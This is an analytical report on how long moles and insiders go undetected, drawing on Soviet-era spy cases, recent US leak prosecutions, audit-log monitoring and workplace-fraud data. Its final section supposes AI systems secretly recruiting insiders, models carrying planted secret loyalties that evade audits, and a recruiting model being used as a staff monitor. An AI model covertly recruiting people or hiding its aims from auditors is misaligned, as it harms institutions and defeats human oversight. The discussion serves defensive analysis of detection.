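Ames and Hanssen betrayed Polyakov, Yuzhin, Martynov and Motorin. Many accounts add Gordievsky, and they may be right, but the KGB recalled him to Moscow four weeks before Ames handed over his main list of names on 13 June 1985. Some reports blame Skripal's exposure on a Spanish intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia, but nobody has proved it. Counting generously, Soviet and Russian counterintelligence found four of the 11 sources by its own work: Penkovsky, Popov, Gordievsky and Skripal. A strict count would exclude all four, because Blake helped expose Penkovsky and Popov, and Western traitors may have exposed the other two.

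The KGB's own explanations don't help settle the doubtful cases. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB tried to protect Ames in 1987 by sending Aleksandr Zhomov, who supervised the teams following CIA officers in Moscow, to pose as a volunteer. Zhomov gave the CIA an accurate list of the sources lost in 1985 and 1986 but attributed every loss to brilliant surveillance and poor American technique. Any Soviet claim to have caught a spy through watchfulness alone could also be meant to protect a source.

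### The losses of 1985 and 1986

Six people in the table were still at large and undetected at the start of 1985, and the KGB had identified all of them by the end of 1986. The CIA Inspector General says the agency lost essentially all its Soviet sources, and an extract from the book *Nightmover* in Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames* puts the total at three dozen agents. The table therefore includes only a small part of the group, and the others may have spied for much less time.

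Leaving out the four officers whom Ames and Hanssen certainly betrayed raises the median from eight years to about nine and a half. But it also discards useful evidence, such as Polyakov's survival for more than twenty years before Ames named him. Medical researchers have a better method for patients who leave a study early. They count each patient as a survivor until the day the patient leaves, then remove that patient from the group still at risk.

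The same calculation works here if betrayal by Ames or Hanssen counts as leaving the study. So does Kulak's death and Poteyev's escape.

| Years after starting | Officers still at risk | Found at about this point | Estimated share still undetected afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | Vetrov, Penkovsky | 82% |
| 6 | 7 | Popov | 70% |
| 9½ | 5 | Skripal | 56% |
| 10½ | 3 | Gordievsky | 37% |

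At six years, for example, seven officers remained at risk and the KGB caught one of them, so the estimated share still uncaught falls by a seventh, from 82% to 70%. It drops below half at about ten and a half years, which is a rough estimate of how long the typical officer in this group would have lasted if Ames and Hanssen had stayed loyal. If Ames also betrayed Gordievsky, the share never falls below 56%, which implies that the typical officer would never have been caught.

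The last step is based on only three people. The method also assumes that the betrayed officers would have run the same risk as the rest if they had not been betrayed, which is doubtful. Polyakov had already retired, so he was probably safer than most. Yuzhin was probably in more danger, because the KGB had begun investigating him before it got his name from the Americans.

The figure of ten and a half years measures how well the KGB and GRU watched their own staff. The fair comparison with the American median is the uncorrected figure of eight years, because sources in foreign services exposed many of the Americans too.

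### Whether a police state finds moles sooner

Soviet security does seem to have made it harder for officers to start working for the West. Nine of the 11 began while posted abroad, where they could meet foreigners without a KGB team following them. The other two, Penkovsky and Vetrov, offered their services in Moscow, and each lasted only about two years.

Tolkachev also started in Moscow. He first handed a note to the CIA's local chief at a petrol station in January 1977. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, explains that CIA headquarters repeatedly refused to answer him because the KGB so often sent false volunteers. This practice protected the Soviet system by making the CIA wary of real volunteers. A CIA officer first spoke to Tolkachev by telephone 14 months after the note and met him on New Year's Day 1979. A less persistent volunteer would have given up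 and would be missing from any list of spies.

Once Tolkachev was in place, his institute's strict rules limited what he could steal but did not expose him. In April 1983, its security staff urgently asked for the names of everyone with access to information about a fighter aircraft's target-recognition system. He had given the CIA that information a month earlier. He burned what he could of his spying equipment and for days expected to be arrested whenever his boss called him in, but no arrest followed. The Soviets apparently made no better use of their access list than the Americans did in the search for Ames. Tolkachev lasted two more years, until Edward Lee Howard betrayed him.

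The KGB and GRU also overlooked ordinary warning signs. Motorin, then a KGB major in Washington, had a car accident with a prostitute in the car, and later traded his official allowance of vodka and cigars for stereo equipment. The FBI used both incidents to recruit him, but his colleagues seem to have missed them.

The most striking failure is the case of Polyakov, whom Hanssen named to the GRU in 1979 or soon after. Moscow recalled Polyakov from India in June 1980 and he retired, but nobody arrested him until 1986, after Ames had named him to the KGB. The GRU may have doubted an anonymous American, or it may have let Polyakov retire quietly to avoid telling its rivals in the KGB that one of its generals was a traitor. Time's *Death of The Perfect Spy* (1994) blames Ames alone, because Hanssen had not yet been exposed. Espionage History Archive (2016) publishes a Russian account in which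 Polyakov betrayed 19 illegals and more than 150 foreign agents. If those figures are even roughly right, the GRU had plenty of reason to look for a mole before Hanssen named Polyakov.

The KGB could act on suspicion alone, but it did not always arrest suspects quickly. KGB officers drugged and interrogated Gordievsky in May 1985, then let him go home while they looked for proof. He escaped to Finland in July in the boot of a British diplomat's car. The KGB had also delayed arresting Penkovsky to see whether more senior officers were involved.

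The death penalty may have lengthened the typical career. Sandy Grimes, who worked on Polyakov's case at the CIA, describes him in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998) as a cautious professional who knew from the day he volunteered that he would be shot if caught. That risk probably discouraged impulsive beginners like those who telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and met an FBI agent instead. Fewer people would have tried, but those who did would have been more careful on average, although Popov is an obvious exception.

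### Sources who are missing

Western services rarely name a source until the other side has found him. The public learned about Tolkachev from the Soviet news agency TASS, and about Polyakov's execution from *Pravda*, almost two years after it happened. Yuzhin, Martynov and Motorin appear in the FBI's court papers against Hanssen. When an officer spies for ten years and retires undetected, there is no trial or announcement, and the service that ran him has good reason to keep quiet while his family lives in Russia. Leaving out such cases makes the median too low.

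Other errors push it up. Herbig's list includes Americans who failed at the first attempt, but hardly anyone outside Russia knows about the Soviet officers who failed at the same stage. The CIA also prefers to publish accounts of long, productive cases. Nobody has the figures to say which of these errors is larger.

Kulak is the only officer in the table who was never exposed in his lifetime, but whether he was a genuine source is disputed. The FBI came to suspect that the KGB had controlled him all along, then changed its mind. Without him, the median would be about seven years. In 1990, about six years after his death, Moscow revoked the title of Hero of the Soviet Union he had won in the Second World War.

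## Computer logs and recent cases: are insiders now found sooner?

An access list, like the one that security staff at Adolf Tolkachev's institute asked for in 1983, shows only who might have read a secret, but a computer can record who did. Each time someone logs in, runs a search, or opens, copies or prints a file, the system records the user, machine, file and time in a log called an audit trail. Audit trails have existed for decades, so whether they help find moles sooner depends mostly on who reads them and when.

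### From old logs to live alerts

For a long time, hardly anyone read the logs until somebody made an accusation, so Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name in the FBI's case system went unnoticed. With continuous monitoring, software checks each entry as it arrives against fixed rules or past behaviour. It might flag someone who opens a restricted file without permission or suddenly prints ten times as much as usual. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation.

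In an agency of 20,000 people with two moles, software that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each working day would raise 20 false alerts a day, or about 5,000 a year.

A log also records what people did but not why. Ana Montes's job was to analyze Cuba, so even a complete record of what she read about it would have looked like diligent work. Monitoring has a better chance of catching people who read things their job doesn't require.

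The United States made monitoring compulsory after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010. Manning was exposed by a hacker who told the authorities about their online conversations, not by a computer alert. President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (2011), published in the Federal Register. According to a White House fact sheet, every agency with classified networks had to put a senior official in charge of protecting them and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

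A year later, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) set out the details. It required agencies to monitor how employees used classified networks, and to gather threat-related information and analyse it in one place. The second requirement might have done more than the first to catch Aldrich Ames, since the CIA's warnings about him were scattered among several offices.

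The standards call for monitoring on "all classified networks", according to a report by Congress's auditors quoted in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *GAO on Insider Threats*. Agencies have been slower to do this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, revised the standards nine years after the original rules (ODNI, 2021). The revision has two levels, and an agency could reach the lower one by monitoring only one of its classified networks.

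### The log that nobody at the FBI read

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest public account of how an agency used its audit trail. After Hanssen's arrest, the inspector general had asked the FBI to set up immediate warnings of unauthorised access to sensitive cases, and checks on employees who searched to see whether they were under investigation. In 2003 the FBI replied that changing its old case system "would not be a smart business decision", because a replacement was coming. It abandoned the replacement in January 2005, and the next one was not due to be finished until December 2009.

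By 2007 the inspector general saw considerable progress in the FBI's computer security, though the FBI has classified what its monitoring can do. But training had got worse. The bureau had closed the 20-person unit that taught staff to use its information systems, and only one instructor was left for the old case system.

The inspector general delayed the review to include the new case of Leandro Aragoncillo, who joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in New Jersey in July 2004. In September he began searching the case system for information about the Philippines, where he was born, and passed what he found to current and former officials there. On 5 November a colleague saw the search terms "Philippines" and "corruption" on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and told the security officer the same day.

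She remembers the officer mentioning a log that would show what Aragoncillo had been reading. The officer says he never considered checking it. He doubted that anyone would misuse a computer whose screen faced the room, and he monitored the office by walking through it a couple of times.

In March 2005 immigration officials asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was interested in a former Philippine police official who had overstayed his visa. Aragoncillo's office suspected he had been misusing databases, but thought it needed permission from headquarters to check the log. Headquarters passed the matter on as ordinary misconduct. The security officer had sat in on the call with the immigration officials, but did not connect it with his colleague's warning until June.

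The first check of the log, in early July, showed that Aragoncillo had regularly searched for his own name. A second check showed that in 11 weeks he had printed or downloaded 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation on 13 July and arrested him on 10 September.

The FBI realized it had a spy about a week after somebody read the log, but eight months after the colleague's warning. The log could have confirmed her suspicion on the day she reported it. Even checking it then would have caught Aragoncillo late, because he had already passed on documents from his previous job in the vice president's office, which he left in April 2002. He therefore went undetected for between three and a half and six years, of which he spent only the last 14 months at the FBI.

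### Quick cases and slow ones

In the table below, the first alert means the first clear sign that secrets had left an institution or that someone was offering them.

| Person | Institution | First known act | First alert | Arrest | Act to alert | Alert to arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality Winner | NSA (contractor) | 9 May 2017 | 30 May 2017 | 3 June 2017 | 3 weeks | 4 days |
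| Nathan Laatsch | DIA | March 2025 | March 2025 | 29 May 2025 | Less than a month | 2 to 3 months |
| Asif Rahman | CIA | Spring 2024 | 18 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | About 6 months | 25 days |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard | January 2022 | Early April 2023 | 13 April 2023 | 15 months | About a week |
| Peyman Kia | Swedish security and military intelligence services | 2011 | About 2017 | September 2021 | About 6 years | About 4 years |
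| Harold Martin | NSA (contractor) | About 1996 | August 2016 | 27 August 2016 | About 20 years | About 2 weeks |

Winner, a linguist, printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to a news site, *The Intercept*. The site showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. The NSA's logs showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Winner, had been in e-mail contact with the site. The FBI arrested her two days before the article came out.

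Rahman began taking secret papers home and sharing them in the spring of 2024, and apparently nobody noticed for months. On 17 October he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran, and they appeared online the next day. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia less than four weeks later, so his case looks almost as quick if the count starts with that leak, his best known.

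Laatsch was an IT specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who leak secrets. The Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* traces the case to a tip the FBI received in March 2025. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he had sent an e-mail offering secrets to a friendly foreign government. The FBI arrested him after he left material at an agreed spot, and he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. His case resembles the stings of the 1980s, so its short duration is weak evidence about how well the DIA's monitoring works.

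Martin took home a huge quantity of NSA material over about twenty years. Prosecutors never showed that he gave any of it to anyone, so he was a hoarder rather than a mole. Still, in all that time his employers failed to notice that the material was gone. The tip that led to him reportedly came from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company whose researchers had received strange messages from him on Twitter.

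Kia spied for Russian military intelligence for ten years with his brother's help. A Stockholm court sentenced him to life in prison in January 2023. Swedish investigators suspected from about 2017 that they had a mole, but took another four years to make an arrest.

### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Teixeira maintained computer networks at an air base in Massachusetts. He received his security clearance in 2021 and began sharing secrets with an online chat group in January 2022, according to The Spokesman-Review. The criminal investigation began only in April 2023, after some of the documents had spread to larger platforms. The Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* reports hundreds of pages of classified material.

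Jack Teixeira's unit had several warnings about him. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. The following month his superiors told him to stop reading deeply into intelligence he didn't need, and in January 2023 someone saw him doing it again. CBS News reported that the Air Force inspector general found members of the unit had failed to act properly after at least four such incidents. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people.

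None of the supervisors knew that he was posting secrets online, but they didn't need to know that to report him. The inspector general thought that proper reports would have shortened the leak by several months. If security officials had cut off his access in September 2022, the leak would have lasted about eight months instead of 15. As with Aragoncillo, the earliest warning came from someone who happened to see something, and the people who received it thought it called only for a private talk.

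### Leakers, spies and two different delays

An institution must first learn that something is missing, and then find out who took it. When an insider leaks documents publicly, the publication reveals the loss and shows investigators which document to look for in the log. This is how the NSA narrowed a large workforce to six names in a few days. Investigators of the Teixeira leak already had his name from the chat platform's records, but a log confirmed that he had opened one of the leaked documents shortly before it appeared online.

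Logs only partly explain such speed, because leakers often gave themselves away before logs existed. In August 1984 a British defence magazine published three secret American satellite photographs. The FBI arrested Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, seven weeks later, helped by evidence from his typewriter ribbon. Logs seem to have cut this stage from weeks to days, a useful gain but a smaller one than a comparison with the years spent looking for Ames would suggest.

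A spy's sponsor keeps stolen material secret, so a theft can go unnoticed for years. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish the tools in March 2017. An internal review found that the system holding the tools did not monitor users, although the government had made monitoring compulsory on classified networks more than three years before the theft. The reviewers wrote that if the tools had gone to a hostile state that kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

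As far as is publicly known, no monitoring alert started the investigation in any of the six cases in the table. Outsiders or publication exposed Winner, Rahman, Teixeira, Laatsch and Martin. How the Swedes came to suspect a mole is less clear. This evidence is biased against monitoring, though, because when an alert stops someone early, the agency may dismiss the person and outsiders never hear of it.

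Several people sentenced in American courts in 2025 and 2026 had passed secrets privately, so their cases are a better guide to how soon spies are found than Winner's or Teixeira's.

| Person | Institution | Began | Arrest | Time to arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jinchao Wei | US Navy | February 2022 | August 2023 | 1½ years |
| Korbein Schultz | US Army intelligence | Mid-2022 | March 2024 | Almost 2 years |
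| David Slater | US Strategic Command | February 2022 | March 2024 | 2 years |
| Michael Schena | State Department | April 2022 | February 2025 | Almost 3 years |

Slater, a retired Army officer working as a civilian, sent secrets about the war in Ukraine to someone he had met on a foreign dating site. *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, a report from the Air Force's investigators (AFOSI), dates his disclosures from February to April 2022. The authorities may therefore have found him within weeks and spent the rest of the two years building a case. Little is public about when anyone first suspected the other three. All four worked on networks covered by the monitoring rules, and their times to arrest are close to the two-year median for American spies of earlier decades.

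In a search for a spy, logs help most when investigators know exactly which file reached the other side, perhaps because a source has seen a copy. If they know only that operations are failing, the log may list everyone who worked on those operations. In the hunt for Ames, investigators could have made such a list by hand, so the lack of a log did not delay them.

### How long workplace fraud lasts

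Businesses have more experience of finding dishonest insiders than intelligence services do. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members about cases they have investigated of people cheating or stealing from their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

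The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. For the American spies on Herbig's list, the median is two years, and 32% lasted at least five. Some difference is to be expected, because stealing money leaves a gap in the accounts, while copying a document leaves the original in place.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. More than half of the tips came from employees, who therefore exposed nearly a quarter of all the cases. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed at most 5%.

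| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
| --- | --- |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months |

ACFE's figures do not establish its conclusion that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than waiting for somebody else to report it. Software may be good at catching simple frauds that would have come to light early anyway, and a fraud that the police are the first to discover is by definition one that every other method has missed.

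Two other comparisons in the data fit the history of moles. Frauds lasted 11 months in organisations with a formal way to report suspicions, such as a hotline, and 17 months in those without one. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Senior people can overrule the checks meant to catch them, and others are more reluctant to question them.

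The median duration of frauds in ACFE's reports fell from 18 months in 2016 to 12 in 2022 and has not changed since. This fall is better evidence of faster detection than any list of recent spies, because ACFE selects cases by when its members investigated them rather than when the fraud began, so frauds of every length can appear in each edition. However, members choose which cases to report, and the mix of countries and industries may have changed. It is also hard to credit the fall to monitoring software, which finds few of the cases.

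Companies that sell monitoring software often quote shorter times. In a 2025 Ponemon Institute survey sponsored by the monitoring company DTEX, organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. More than half of those incidents came from carelessness, such as sending a file to the wrong person, so the average is a poor guide to how long a deliberate thief goes unnoticed. DTEX also had an interest in the result.

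### Whether detection has become faster

Because of right truncation, a list of spies who began after the 2012 standards would make detection look faster even if monitoring had achieved nothing. Suppose that new spies had started at an even rate since November 2012 and took as long to catch as the 209 on Herbig's list. Among those arrested by now, only about one in ten would have gone undetected for five years or more, compared with 32% on her list. The median would have fallen from two years to under one.

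Manuel Rocha, Peter Debbins and Alexander Yuk Ching Ma had all stopped spying or lost their official access by about 2012, before the new rules could have had much effect. These very long recent cases therefore do not show that monitoring has failed.

Logs therefore probably help investigators identify a leaker within days, and they could expose an insider who reads material far outside his job, if someone checks them. There is much weaker evidence that logs have shortened the careers of moles in general. They may also have deterred some people from starting, but a list of arrests could not show this.

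Governments could test the claim by copying ACFE's method. For every insider they identify, including those they dismiss quietly, they would record the date of the first known act, the date and source of the first alert, and the date someone first checked the log. Sorting those cases by year of discovery would show whether the time from first act to first alert is shrinking, without waiting decades for everyone who began in 2012 to be found.

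## Estimating how long people recruited by AI might go unnoticed

An AI-recruited insider is someone inside an institution whom an AI system has persuaded, paid or deceived into serving its ends. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which such a person served an AI secretly for months, let alone years. The lack of cases is weak evidence that there are none. AI agents that can hold a long conversation and pay for work are so new that none of their recruits could have lasted very long yet. Any estimate therefore has to start from human spies and adjust for what is different about an AI.

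### Observed events, tests and conjecture

AI systems already direct people, but openly. In August 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that Anthropic's Claude, under the name Luna, was managing the staff of a San Francisco shop. The shop fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out.

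AI agents can also hire strangers. RentAHuman, an online marketplace for this purpose, opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks on public view that month and found that 99 had come through software channels rather than the website. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't show that an AI chose the tasks. Some tasks were plainly abusive, such as opening fraudulent accounts, but the clear evidence of abuse pointed to human customers, and the evidence of agents acting on their own was only suggestive. By December RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile isn't evidence that its owner has done any work.

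Some people act for a chatbot without pay. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to it campaigned openly for its return, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. There is no good evidence that the model organised the campaign.

Hackers working for governments also use AI. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean groups have used AI to impersonate job recruiters. Anyone who agrees to spy after such an approach is working for a foreign government, so the historical record on moles applies directly to them.

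Experiments show that AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 15,000 British adults. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI by 21. However, the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, and betraying an employer is far riskier than signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus.

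The rest is conjecture. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American technology-policy group SCSP, proposes that AI could build relationships with hundreds of possible spies at once. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through people they hire online. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises an argument by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that someone could build an AI with a secret loyalty to a small group and use it to seize power. They think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of such tampering, rates the threat from insiders as moderately likely. In these secret-loyalty scenarios, the AI itself is the mole, and anyone it recruited would ultimately be serving a human.

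### Why recruits are the closest match

Many volunteer spies failed when they first approached a foreign government. An AI can make the first approach itself, and even someone who offers to help a chatbot unasked doesn't have to contact a watched embassy. People who work for an AI are therefore better compared with recruited spies than with volunteers.

Of every 100 recruits on Herbig's list of American spies, about 80 were still undetected after one year, 48 after five and 30 after ten. The risk of discovery was 20% in the first year, about 12% a year for the next four, and about 9% a year for the five after that.

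These recruits are far from an exact match for people recruited by AI. Family or friends brought in about a third of them, and an AI would have no such tie to the people it recruits. A few were never in a real spy's position. Stewart Nozette, a scientist counted as a recruit for Israel, was approached by an FBI agent posing as an Israeli officer and lasted less than seven weeks. With only 87 recruits, chance alone could also move the five-year figure by about ten percentage points in either direction.

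The larger problem is that the list leaves out recruits who were never caught. The table shows how the figures change under two assumptions about how many there were, and includes volunteers and workplace fraud for comparison.

| Still undetected, out of 100 | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits who were eventually caught | 80 | 48 | 30 |
| The same, plus one never caught for every two caught | 87 | 65 | 53 |
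| The same, plus one never caught for each one caught | 90 | 74 | 65 |
| Volunteers who were eventually caught | 44 | 19 | 8 |
| Workplace frauds that came to light | About 50 | 5 | Unknown |

The table includes fraud because an AI might recruit people in companies, which rarely have counterintelligence units. But fraud is probably easier to detect than secret help for an AI.

A reasonable range for people recruited by AI is therefore 45 to 90 still undetected after one year and 5 to 75 after five. These ranges are too wide to plan around, and the central figures of 80 and 48 shouldn't be quoted without them.

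None of this applies to someone who does a single errand for $25, the median price on the marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied. Such workers are more like the low-paid people Russia has hired for covert actions in Europe than like any mole.

### What becomes of the routes of exposure

Sources inside the foreign intelligence services they worked for have probably exposed about two-thirds of the American spies who managed to pass information. An AI acting for itself has no such service, so no officer can defect with its files. If a human gave the AI a secret loyalty, that person or an accomplice could confess, which would partly replace defectors as a way of exposing the people it recruited.

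Investigators could question other copies of the model, but a copy is less useful than a defector. It may share the original's inclinations without having a record of its conversations, so investigators might learn that the model tends to recruit people but not whom it has recruited.

Even the inclination may be hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave models of three sizes secret loyalties and tested whether auditors could discover the loyalties from the models' behaviour. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model was meant to serve, but still usually failed. Checking the training data worked much better, reliably identifying the examples that had created the loyalty, but it would not help with an AI whose aims nobody had planted.

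The nearest equivalent to a defector's files is the AI developer's record of conversations. It could be better evidence than Vasili Mitrokhin's notes from the KGB archive, because it would contain the exact words, the date and the user's account. But the record exists only if a company runs the model and keeps its conversations, and it is useful only if somebody reads it. The FBI, for example, was slow to read Leandro Aragoncillo's log.

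Reviewers can't read every conversation, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. If each person had one conversation, software that wrongly flagged one in a million conversations would produce a few hundred false alerts a week, which a team of reviewers could handle. An error rate of one in ten thousand would produce tens of thousands of false alerts a week.

An AI also has to communicate electronically, unless it can get a person to carry its messages. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI is making electronic communication less secure. If so, an AI recruiter would be relying on a channel that is becoming easier to attack.

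Screening by marketplaces could do part of what surveillance of embassies once did. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for screening tasks, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, only one of them wrongly. The marketplace had no such screening at the time. The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after sorting these by hand.

Payments leave traces too. RentAHuman holds money in escrow until a job is done, which creates a record of who paid whom. But a recruit may receive very little or nothing, so payment records are more likely to confirm a suspicion than to raise one.

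Colleagues and relatives can still report what they see, but some recruits may show no signs of hiding anything. Nearly all of the 303 tasks carried a label saying the customer was human, including all 99 that came through software, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether that was true. Someone who believes he is doing market research won't act nervously, and he can't confess to working for an AI. But he also has no reason to keep the work secret, and he may tell his employer right away if he learns the truth.

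Recruits and the AI will also keep making mistakes. Luna forgot its own rules and, according to Pandey, the experiment showed how hard it is for AI agents to act without a direct prompt. A handler with those weaknesses would probably lose touch with a recruit or give him away. But this was one system in the summer of 2026, and later ones may not have the same faults.

### Ten recruits instead of one

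Suppose an AI has ten recruits in one institution, each with a 20% chance of discovery in the first year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten go undetected that year is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The institution therefore has about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

An institution that finds one recruit may still miss others. On average, it would find two of the ten and miss eight. How many more it finds depends on what connects the recruits to each other.

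| Connection between the ten | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 2 |
| After the first discovery, an even chance of finding each of the others | 89% | About 5½ |
| The first discovery exposes everyone | 89% | About 9 |
| One shared weakness exposes all ten or nobody | 20% | 2 |

Real spy networks have behaved in more than one of these ways. Herbig lists five people who began spying for Cuba between 1991 and 1995 and were arrested within three days of one another in September 1998. Police arrested Clyde Conrad, who ran a spy ring in the US Army in Germany, in August 1988, but the FBI didn't arrest Kelly Warren, a member of his ring, until 1997.

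People recruited through the same company's model could be exposed almost as quickly as the Cuban group. Once investigators found one recruitment conversation, they could search the company's records for others like it, but only if they realised that an AI was involved. If they treated the first recruit as an ordinary thief, they would have no reason to search, and the other nine would be at no greater risk than before.

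The 89% is also based on a figure from spies who were caught. If half of recruits are never caught, each recruit's chance of being caught in the first year falls to 10%, and the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls to 65%.

### Faster or slower than in espionage

The best reason to expect faster detection is the number of people who would say no. An AI that approached hundreds of employees would leave far more witnesses than a careful KGB officer did. If 95 people turned it down and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the institution would have a 99% chance of receiving at least one report. If most of them took the message for spam and each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the institution's chance would fall to 62%. Someone would then have to act on the report, which the FBI failed to do when Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law reported him.

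Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the donation study, contacted participants again five to ten months after the earlier conversations about politics, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI would probably have to keep persuading its recruits, as Stasi officers did when new agents had second thoughts. Each further conversation adds to the record, and each person who drops out could tell someone. However, these experiments tested short conversations with strangers, so they are a poor guide to what happens when someone confides in the same chatbot every day for a year.

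The best reason to expect slower detection is that there would be no foreign defector to expose people recruited by AI. If nothing replaced foreign sources, and the yearly risk of detection after the first year fell by two-thirds as a result, about 68 of 100 recruits would still be undetected after five years instead of 48, and almost 60 after ten years instead of 30. If conversation records and reports from staff instead doubled the historical risk in every year, about 20 would still be undetected after five years and 7 after ten.

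Ordinary work may also provide unplanned cover. The shop's employees were supposed to do what Luna told them. As more people take instructions from AI at work, a colleague who sees someone following such instructions will have nothing unusual to report. An institution may use the model that did the recruiting to look for suspicious behaviour among its staff, which would put the model in much the same position as Ames or Hanssen.

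A secret loyalty planted by a senior person could be even harder to uncover because that person could overrule the checks, as executives can when they commit fraud.

If a company runs the model and reads its records, recruits who know they are doing something wrong will probably be detected faster in their first year than human spies were. There is less reason for optimism about recruits who get through that year, because the route that exposed most established spies has no proven replacement, and records become less useful if the company deletes them before anyone knows what to look for.

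### What an institution could measure

The easiest thing to check is how long records are kept. The typical recruit on Herbig's list went undetected for about four and a half years. In most such cases, a company that kept conversations for six months would have lost the earliest ones by the time the recruit was detected.

An institution could also test whether its staff report approaches. After warning employees that it runs such tests, it could send them harmless offers of paid outside work from an unidentified customer, then record how many report the offer and how long they take. This would replace the guesses of 1% and 5% with a measured rate, although staff who expect a test may be more alert than usual.

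Records of real incidents could include the dates when a person first acted on an AI's improper instructions, when someone first noticed, and when investigators realised that an AI was behind it. The last date matters because an institution can catch a recruit without ever learning that he was working for an AI.

With enough incidents, an organization could estimate how many recruited people it had missed, which it couldn't do from a list of arrests. Suppose staff reports identify ten people and a separate review of computer records identifies eight, with four people in both groups. The reports identified four of the eight people found by the review, so they may have identified half of everyone recruited. If so, there are 20 people in all, of whom 14 are known and six are not.

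Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, so it gives too low a total if the people who are easy to find in one search are also easy to find in the other. It would be useless for one or two moles, but it could work for minor, more common breaches, such as giving an outside AI system documents that it shouldn't have.
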